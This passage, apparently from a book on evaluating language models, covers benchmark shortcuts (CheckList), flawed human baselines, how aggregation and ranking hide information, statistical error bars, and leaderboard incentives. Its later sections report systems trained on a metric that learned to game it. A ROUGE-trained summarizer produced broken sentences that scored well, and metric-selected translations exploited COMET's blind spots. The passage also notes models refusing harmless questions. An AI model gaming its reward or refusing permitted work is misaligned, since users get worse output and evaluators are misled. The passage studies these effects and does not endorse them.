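HANS tested for shortcuts that its makers already suspected. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a more general method based on software testing. A tester lists skills, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first uses simple sentences with a known answer. The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typo or a different city name. The third makes a change that should shift the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint. Testers can use templates to generate hundreds of sentences from one idea. The approach resembles King's test suites, in which each sentence checks one thing.

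Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to three commercial services for *sentiment analysis*, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. They also tested BERT and the related model RoBERTa, which had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2. The table gives failure rates from late 2019.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation: "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
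| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| A change of opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| A different place name changes the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

About 18% of the SST-2 examples that Ribeiro and colleagues checked contain some form of negation, and BERT got 91.5% of these right. A developer who looked only at that figure would have concluded that BERT could handle negation.

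BERT and RoBERTa had learned from film reviews, but they did better than the commercial services on almost every test, except those with a neutral answer, which SST-2 does not include. The services had customers, and their makers advertised them for social media posts like the ones in the tests. In this case, the models with high benchmark scores were more reliable than the services, although the scores exaggerated how reliable the models were.

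BERT and RoBERTa had both passed the human score on QQP, with about 91% accuracy each. But BERT failed 98.0% of tests that paired a question like "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" with the same question about eating *before* 10pm, and RoBERTa failed 34.4%. RoBERTa also failed 98.6% of tests that paired a question with its passive form, such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"

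As with any test suite, these rates do not show how often a user would encounter an error. Passing a test also proves little. The commercial services all treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues took this to mean only that the services were not unfair enough to fail the test.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the method helped other people find faults. They split 18 NLP practitioners into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test BERT on QQP. The testers rated how serious each fault was, and the last row shows how many they considered worth fixing.

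| | No help | List of skills | List of skills and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of skills, which was free to use. The templates produced far more sentences but added fewer than one fault per person, and with six people in a group, that difference could easily be chance. Someone who hadn't written any of the tests rated the faults again and reached nearly the same totals.

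The researchers also spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already tested its product on public benchmarks and on its own sets, including one for negation, and had fixed many faults that customers reported. During the session, it still came up with about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many faults it hadn't known about. There was no comparison group, so any five-hour review might have found some of these faults. But the session suggests that even a well-tested commercial product could benefit from being tested one skill at a time.

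### Were the scores superhuman?

By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place on GLUE and eighth on SuperGLUE, and some researchers described the leading systems as superhuman. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the benchmarks' makers had obtained the human scores and concluded that the comparison was unfair.

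Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE using non-expert crowdworkers, who received short instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items, and the majority answer counted. On QQP the workers scored more than 10 points below BERT, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman struggled to write brief instructions that matched the labels. When they limited BERT to 1,000 training pairs, it did worse than the workers. On items where all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT across GLUE grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. This suggests that unclear labels had lowered people's scores more than BERT's. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative.

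Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on other tasks, and low pay may have led to careless work. Most tasks scored the majority answer of several people, which corrects individual slips, but WiC averaged individual scores. On most tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions that systems had to answer, such as 100 of the 3,245 in BoolQ.

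Testing people on a random sample of questions makes the comparison with systems imprecise, but the sample is as likely to overstate human performance as to understate it. With 100 questions, the human score of 89.0% on BoolQ has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be luck.

Errors in the reference answers are a more serious problem. One MultiRC item labels "Mass of the object" true and "The object's mass" false. For WiC, the researchers showed six items to 25 people at a language technology conference, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. Wrong labels can lower a system's score too, but a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the habits behind those labels, while a person who reads the text carefully will be marked wrong.

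The systems had therefore beaten the score of lightly trained workers on tests with some faulty answers. Declerck and colleagues say that without a fair comparison, nobody could conclude that either the systems or people were better.

### What came after

The leading systems on SuperGLUE had trained on examples of each task, whereas ChatGPT could attempt the tasks from instructions alone. In early tests in 2023, it scored 86.8% on BoolQ and 58.0% on COPA, well below the specialised systems. On SuperGLUE, it would have ranked below models that could do much less. Developers now compare general-purpose models mainly on examination questions, mathematics, programming and longer practical tasks. Another approach, used by the DynaBench platform, is to have people keep writing new examples that the latest models get wrong. Declerck and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it can give too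 much weight to rare cases and to one model's weaknesses.

The failure rates from HANS and CheckList do not describe the models of 2026, which differ greatly from BERT in size and training. Some rates had already fallen sharply with RoBERTa, which came out less than a year after BERT and failed 7.2% of the tests with negation at the end of the sentence, compared with BERT's 84.8%.

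## What information is lost when performance becomes one number?

GLUE's leaderboard reduces hundreds of thousands of answers from each system to a single rank in four steps. A scoring rule turns each output into an item score, a metric combines the item scores for each task, an average combines the task scores, and a ranking keeps only the order of the averages. At each step, different inputs can produce the same result, so someone who sees only the result can't recover the inputs.

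### From an output to an item score

Suppose a test question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and the right answer is four. One system answers "five", a second answers "five, but some mugs are hard to see", a third answers "forty", and a fourth refuses to answer. If answers are marked only right or wrong, all four systems get zero, although a user would have good reason to trust some more than others.

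*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, gave 18 language models 544 questions meant to be easy for people. The researchers then had one of the models sort the wrong answers. About 40% were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, though a second model that repeated the sorting put the figure at 32%. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't sort the right answers this way, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful warning or whether the models hedge just as often when they are right.

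A single score also doesn't distinguish refusals from other failures. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless, which is reasonable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its result on the benchmark's main measure from 67.4% to 63.0%.

MUC's half credit and ATIS's double penalty for wrong answers kept some of these differences. But they are lost again when the scores are added up, because two half-right entries get the same total as one right entry and one wrong one.

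### One attempt or several

Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A score from a single attempt records only one of these outcomes.

Suppose System A always answers the same 96 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other four, while System B has a 96% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Both average 96% on a single attempt. If a system has to answer a question correctly four times in a row, A still succeeds on 96% of the questions, but B succeeds on only about 85% (0.96 to the fourth power). A's users could also learn which four questions to avoid, while B could fail on any question.

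Kelly and colleagues measured this difference with 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family had an original question and three variants that changed details such as names, word order or layout. Every model answered every question six times. A question's consistency score is the chance that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all right. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-attempt score is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no error. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 attempts succeed.

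| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The benchmark's five best models, shown in the first five rows, were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, was 6.6 points behind the leader on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

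Some of this fall is arithmetic, because 16 attempts give a model 16 chances to fail. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would answer correctly all 16 times only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed six times out of six, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The single-attempt score combines these two kinds of failure, so it can't predict the consistency score.

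The two measures, however, rank the 18 models almost identically. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, and the gaps between them are well within the margins of error. Someone could therefore use either measure to find out which model is better, but would need the second to judge whether a model can be left to work unsupervised.

The failure rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one model had failed during development. Four people answered the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right. They answered it only once, so there is no human consistency score for comparison.

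### From item scores to a metric

A single score doesn't show which kinds of errors a system makes. A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 has an F-measure of 0.643, and so does a system with 0.643 on both. If a collection of documents contains 1,000 facts, the first system finds 500 of them and adds about 56 false ones, while the second finds 643 and adds 357 false ones. A publisher who printed the results unchecked would prefer the first system. An investigator with time to check every entry might prefer the second, since it misses fewer facts.

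Metrics also leave out which items a system got right. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, and System A gets 800 right and System B gets 820. Many patterns of answers could produce these totals, including the two below.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 800 | 650 |
| Only A right | 0 | 150 |
| Only B right | 20 | 170 |
| Neither right | 180 | 30 |

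The published scores are 80% and 82% in both patterns. In the first, a company that replaced A with B would gain 20 right answers and lose none. In the second, it would gain 170 and lose 150, and customers who relied on those 150 would notice. The company might do better to keep both systems in that case, because at least one of them is right on 970 questions.

### From several tasks to an average

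Suppose one system scores 95, 95 and 50 on three tasks, and another scores 80 on each. Both average 80. If the third task is a choice between two equally common answers, the first system could have got its 50 by guessing. A buyer who needs only the first two tasks should choose the first system, and one who needs the third should avoid it, but neither could tell this from the average.

Other averages can separate these two systems. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* notes that SPEC's computer hardware benchmarks used a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. This gives the uneven system 76.7 and the even one 80. It also creates new ties, since a system scoring 100, 80 and 64 would also get 80. Santy and Bhattacharya (2021), in *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards*, suggest publishing a measure of how a system's performance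 is distributed across tasks. The standard deviation would be about 21 for the uneven system and 0 for the even one. Readers would know that the uneven system has a weak spot, but would need the separate scores to find it.

Separate scores are less precise than the average because each is based on fewer items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had almost the same overall consistency, 76.6% and 76.4%. Argon led 88.9% to 74.2% on reasoning and language, while Terra led 71.4% to 66.7% on questions about pictures. But the reasoning and language group had only 18 question families, and the margins of error overlap widely, so even the gap of almost 15 points could be due to chance.

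When a benchmark averages its tasks with equal weight, tasks with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. If the systems' scores range from 50 to 90 on one task and from 88 to 92 on another, the first task will largely decide their order. A developer would probably also find it easier to gain ten points on the first task than two on the second, and the easier improvement would raise the average more.

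### From scores to ranks

Ranking discards the size of the gaps, so readers can't tell whether first and second place are ten points apart or a tenth of a point. Some benchmarks discard this information earlier, by ranking systems on each task and then combining the ranks. This prevents a task with widely spread scores from dominating the result, but it introduces another problem.

In the example below, A and B are the original entrants. A beats B on two of the three tasks, so it has the better average rank. Then C and D join.

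| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 78 | 60 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 80 | 74 | 66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 64 | – | 2.67 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 62 | – | 3.67 |

On the first two tasks, C and D finish below both A and B, so the ranks of A and B don't change. On the third, C and D finish between B and A, which pushes A from second place to fourth. B now leads overall, although both systems' answers and average scores (74.3 for A and 73.3 for B) are unchanged.

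The problem is well known in the study of elections. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and systems as candidates. The conditions are then:

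- If every task ranks one system above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the overall order by itself.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for any combination of task rankings.

Average rank fails the third condition, as adding C and D shows. So does the *win rate*, which is how often a system beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task.

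Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, because they use the size of the scores as well as the order of the systems. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages by simulating the replacement of some of a task's reference answers with random ones. This moves every system's score towards the guessing rate without changing the order. If half the answers on a two-choice task are random, for example, scores of 90 and 80 become about 70 and 65. The gap between the systems halves, so the task has less influence on the average.

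For each benchmark, Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random answers that would change the overall ranking most. They also measured *diversity*, which is how much the ranking of the systems differs between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. The Open LLM Leaderboard in the table averaged six varied tests of language models.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of systems reversed | Largest move by one system, as a share of the maximum possible |
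|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. This makes sense because if all tasks rank the systems in the same order, changing the tasks' weights can't alter the overall ranking. The more the tasks disagree, the more the ranking depends on the weights. A broad benchmark covers more skills, but its overall ranking therefore depends more on its designers' choices.

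The figures in the table exaggerate the practical problem because they come from a search for the worst case. In that search, almost all of a task's answers could be random, which nearly removes the task and is hard to call an irrelevant change. A milder test kept at least half of the original answers, which is equivalent to giving some tasks up to twice the weight of others. Designers could easily disagree about weights by that much. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the milder test still reversed the order of 13% of pairs and moved one model by 45% of the maximum.

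Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for rank reversals in published results. They used Stanford's HELM evaluation of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and ranked the models by accuracy, response time and answer length. In world history, adding Llama-2, a weak but fairly fast model, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below two models it had previously outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

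Comparing the models two at a time, and letting the majority of metrics decide each comparison, would prevent such reversals, because the result for two models then can't depend on a third. But the comparisons can form a circle, as in formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Response time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
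| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so no ranking of the three models can agree with all three comparisons.

Gordienko and colleagues searched through different metrics and models and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Circles were much less common in a broad set of comparisons, most of them among three to five models, where majority voting produced a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and was consistent 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting therefore works for many real sets of rankings, even though, by Arrow's theorem, no method works for every possible set. Where it fails, the researchers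 recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

### When is a gap too small to mean anything?

A rank also gives no hint of how much it owes to the particular questions in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions:

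Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the standard error for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. At a score of 50%, it is about 4 points. If two models are compared only from their published scores, the gap has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

With the item scores, a researcher can judge a lead better by comparing the two systems question by question. In Pattern 1 above, the systems differ on 20 questions, and B is right on all of them. If they were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur about once in 500,000 trials. In Pattern 2, they differ on 320 questions, which B wins by 170 to 150. Equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The same two-point lead is therefore almost certainly real in Pattern 1 and quite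 possibly luck in Pattern 2, but the totals alone can't show which pattern produced it. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that comparing individual questions reduces the necessary gap from 11 points to 8. Also averaging several attempts at each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, are 250 problems in several languages, and a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error almost doubled. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage, it tripled.

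Miller gives a fictional example in which a buyer compares two models, Dreadnought and Galleon, on three benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 points on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks, but the 95% confidence intervals for its two leads include zero. The only reliable difference is Galleon's lead on MATH, although it is the smallest of the three.

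Leaderboards make the problem worse because readers use them to compare many models at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs by the 5% standard. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair seemed to differ. A stricter threshold for each pair solves this. He then compared six real models that scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions. A list from first to sixth place would imply that all 15 pairs differed, but only five did by the 5% standard, and only three by the stricter threshold.

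Larger benchmarks separate systems better, though not always well enough. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) examined a published table of nine older models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant after correction. Question-by-question results were unavailable, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing their answers to each question would probably have confirmed some of the three gaps.

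Small test sets can hide real improvements as well as create false ones. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that several GLUE tasks had too few test items for most attempted comparisons with the best existing models, so a researcher with a slightly better method had little chance of showing that it was better. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about a 75% chance of detecting a real difference of one BLEU point.

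The MUC organisers tested whether their rankings could be due to chance in the early 1990s, but in 2024 Miller found that most question-and-answer benchmarks still lacked error bars. Error bars would solve only part of the problem, because with a million questions, a lead of a fifth of a point could be statistically significant and still make no difference to users.

### What a leaderboard rewards and what users need

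Even a reliable ranking may reflect the wrong priorities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, make this argument in economic terms. They compare the *utility*, or benefit, that people get from a model with the value a leaderboard in effect assigns to it. The leaderboard would be a good guide if the two always rose and fell together, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that there are three mismatches.

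Any gain in accuracy is worth something to a model's users, but on a leaderboard a gain counts only if it lifts the model past a rival. In one example, a simple word-sequence model scores 78% on a task, an older type of neural network scores 81%, and a model based on BERT scores 92%. Many people might want a light, cheap model with about 85% accuracy, but a developer has little to gain on the leaderboard by building one. Among these three models, it would rank second with any score between 81% and 92%, so improving it from 85% to 90% would not change its rank. On a crowded leaderboard, it would rank far lower. Most entries on the leaderboard for the inference dataset SNLI were big models with more than 85% accuracy.

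The second mismatch is that accuracy-based rankings leave out what users pay for computers and electricity and how long they wait for answers. A top-ranked model can therefore be worthless to someone who can't afford to run it. When Ethayarajh and Jurafsky were writing, GPT-3 had set records on several tasks, but most researchers could not have run a model of its size themselves.

Robustness is the third thing a single score can leave out. Users benefit when a model handles unfamiliar text, resists inputs designed to make it fail and works equally well for different groups of people, but these qualities raise its rank only if the test set happens to measure them. The researchers acknowledge some exceptions. The SNLI leaderboard listed model size without ranking by it, and StereoSet ranked models by how unbiased they were.

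The premise about cost is true of a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone. The premise about steps of rank is more debatable, because leaderboards usually publish scores as well, and a user can see that 90% is better than 85%. It is more convincing as a claim about what motivates developers. Interviews by Gururaja and colleagues give that claim some support, since NLP researchers described the bold entry in the results table as a typical paper's immediate goal.

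The main counter-evidence comes from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. ELECTRA trained up to several hundred times faster than earlier models of its type, and its comparable GLUE scores helped make the case for it. Developers built both because efficient models are useful, even though the leaderboards didn't reward efficiency. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore claim only that more people would work on such models if leaderboards also measured efficiency, and they don't estimate how many more. One case that fits their view is ALBERT, a model designed to be small and efficient. Santy and Bhattacharya report that its makers also released a much larger version to compete on the leaderboard.

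Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can suit everyone, because users want different things. They propose that leaderboards require figures such as model size, energy use and response time, since few developers will volunteer them. Users could then filter out models that are too slow or too large and set their own weights for the rest, as the DynaBench platform allows. A leaderboard for one type of user could use weights based on surveys that ask, for example, how much people would pay to cut response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. It could also infer the weights from the models people already use, but figures on use are rarely public, and people may have chosen without knowing the alternatives.

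The weights can differ greatly between uses of machine translation. Santy and Bhattacharya point out that a translator on a phone has to be small and save energy. Live subtitles have to appear quickly and should not keep changing. In a court, a system should decline to translate a passage when its confidence is low. They list 12 properties that a translation leaderboard could report and estimate the work involved. Model size and response time are easy to obtain, while judging whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original requires people or specialised systems. A disclosure rule would therefore tend to produce the figures that are easy to measure, which are not always the ones users need most.

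### Reporting several measures

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), was a large attempt to put this advice into practice. Its founding paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), set out to map the many possible uses of language models and the qualities people might want from them. When it started in November 2022, HELM measured accuracy, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency (Liang, Mai and colleagues, *HELM Lite*, 2023).

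HELM still ranked models by win rate, so its results could shift when new models were added. A newer leaderboard in the series, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), gives each model a mean score. It also publishes every request and response, which restores more of the lost information than any extra metric would. Readers can use the original outputs to look for near misses, compare two models question by question, or rescore everything by a different rule.

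Reporting of price and speed remains uneven in 2026. The home page of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* still lists efficiency among its measures, but the project went into maintenance mode on 1 June. The main results table of *Humanity's First Exam*, from November, gives margins of error and five measures of accuracy and consistency for each model, but no price or response time. The closest substitute is the average number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, that a model generated while reasoning, which was 204 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 9,852 for Gemini 4 Neon. Kelly and colleagues warn that companies count these tokens differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

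The omission matters because users can often choose how much reasoning to pay for. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting. Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on pictures. Someone who mainly needs help with pictures could therefore choose low effort and lose very little. They would have to look beyond the main results table to learn this, and they would still not know how much money or time it saved.

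## What happens when a system is trained to raise its score?

A leaderboard may lead a buyer to choose the wrong system, but the buyer can only choose from the finished systems on offer and doesn't change them. Developers can also use a metric to influence a system's outputs. They can have it generate many outputs and keep the one that scores best, or they can train it on the metric, adjusting it after each scored output so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Training repeats this adjustment many times. If the metric rewards something users don't want, the system will probably produce it by chance at some point, and training will then make it more common. Goodhart's law therefore applies more strongly to training than to a choice between a few finished systems.

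### BLEU and ROUGE

Much of the early evidence concerns two metrics that compare a system's text with text written by people. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many of the output's *n-grams*, or runs of n consecutive words, also occur in a reference translation. It does this for runs of one to four words, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄, and takes their geometric mean:

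BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get high precision by translating only the easy words. If the output has length c and the reference has length r, BP equals 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) works through a sentence about a man boarding a plane. One system's translation begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends with "which will to Miami, Florida". Four human translations serve as references, and punctuation marks count as words.

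| Length of n-gram | Number in the output | Number found in a reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The output is as long as the nearest reference, so there is no penalty, and the formula gives a BLEU score of about 0.42. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set instead of scoring single sentences.

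ROUGE, from 2004, applies the same idea to summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. ROUGE originally emphasized recall, meaning how much of the reference the summary covered, but researchers often report an F-measure.

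With BLEU and ROUGE, developers of translation and summarising systems could test every small change automatically, as speech researchers already did. Once people have written the reference texts, a program can score any number of outputs against them at almost no cost. BLEU scores also agreed with human judgements in early tests, including a ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems. By 2006, according to Callison-Burch and colleagues, conference papers routinely presented a higher BLEU score as evidence of better translation without showing any example translations, and developers were tuning their systems directly to raise their BLEU scores.

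### Where BLEU and human judges disagreed

BLEU puts few limits on word order. The 18-word sample sentence contains 10 pairs of adjacent words that match a reference, so it can be cut into eight pieces without splitting a matching pair. Those pieces can go in any of 40,320 orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on) without lowering the score. One version begins "which will he was, when taken". BLEU also gives as much credit for "the" as for "plane", and none for a synonym that no reference uses.

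No real system would shuffle its sentences like this, so the example only shows what BLEU allows. Practical evidence comes from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by the US standards institute NIST. Judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. The entry they ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU. In one sentence it had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and the phrase earned no credit on BLEU although the meaning was the same. A rival translation had a similar number of matches with the reference but left out the boycott. The judges gave the first translation 5 and 4 for meaning, and the rival 3 and 2.

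English speakers working without the Arabic text had produced the winning entry by choosing between machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the scores for meaning across all seven entries, but 87% when the edited entry was left out. BLEU therefore ranked the six fully automatic systems fairly well, but all six used the same statistical approach, and developers had tuned most of them to BLEU.

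Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared statistical systems with Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. They chose one statistical system because its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges scored 300 sentences translated from French, and their scores showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. Nobody had edited these translations, so human editing can't explain the whole problem.

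The critics still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system, for comparing similar systems and even for tuning, until somebody proposed a better metric.

### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tested what tuning to a metric does to the text. They trained a neural network on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in three ways:

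- *Imitation*: the network learned to predict each next word of a summary written by a person.
- *ROUGE only*: starting from the imitation version, the network wrote two summaries of an article, one from its most likely words and one partly at random. If the random one had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made its words more likely, and otherwise less likely.
- *Mixed*: training combined both goals.

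The ROUGE-only method is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a score, called the reward, for its output. Five crowdworkers rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
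| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only version scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but people rated it lowest on both scales. Its most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. Its summary of a motor racing story ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." but had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 42 for the imitation version and 44 for the mixed one. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

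This is strong evidence about the effect of training, because the three versions shared a network and a dataset. It covers only one kind of network, and the raters didn't score factual accuracy separately. The mixed version's racing summary was easier to read, but it wrongly described Jenson Button as a team-mate of another driver in the story.

The paper's abstract also shows how tempting it is to report a high score. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16, which the ROUGE-only version achieved. The next sentence reports that people found the model's summaries to be of higher quality, but they gave those ratings to the mixed version.

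### Translations selected by COMET

Counting shared words penalises good paraphrases, so translation researchers have increasingly used learned metrics. The best known is COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict how people would rate a new one. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) says COMET has consistently correlated best with human judgement. It also warns that biases in COMET's training can matter when researchers use the metric in unusual ways, and that published work has been unclear about which COMET model and settings produced a score.

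Developers also use such metrics to choose a system's output without changing the system itself. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system generates many candidate translations of a sentence. The metric scores each candidate against the others, as if they were references, and the system returns the one with the highest average score.

If developers then report the same metric as evidence of quality, they will exaggerate the gain. Manheim and Garrabrant explained that choosing the translation with the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If error and true quality are independent and vary equally, the user gets a better translation, but half of the reported improvement is error. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) calls this kind of distortion metric bias. A different learned metric is a safer check, though it isn't fully independent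 if both metrics were trained on similar ratings.

Some of the errors are systematic. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the metric COMET to select translations between English and German to expose its blind spots. They found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. These mistakes matter a great deal to someone translating a contract or a prescription, who might well prefer a clumsier sentence with the right figure. Extra training on artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness.

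### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a simple metric can reward a bad habit such as guessing. Many benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

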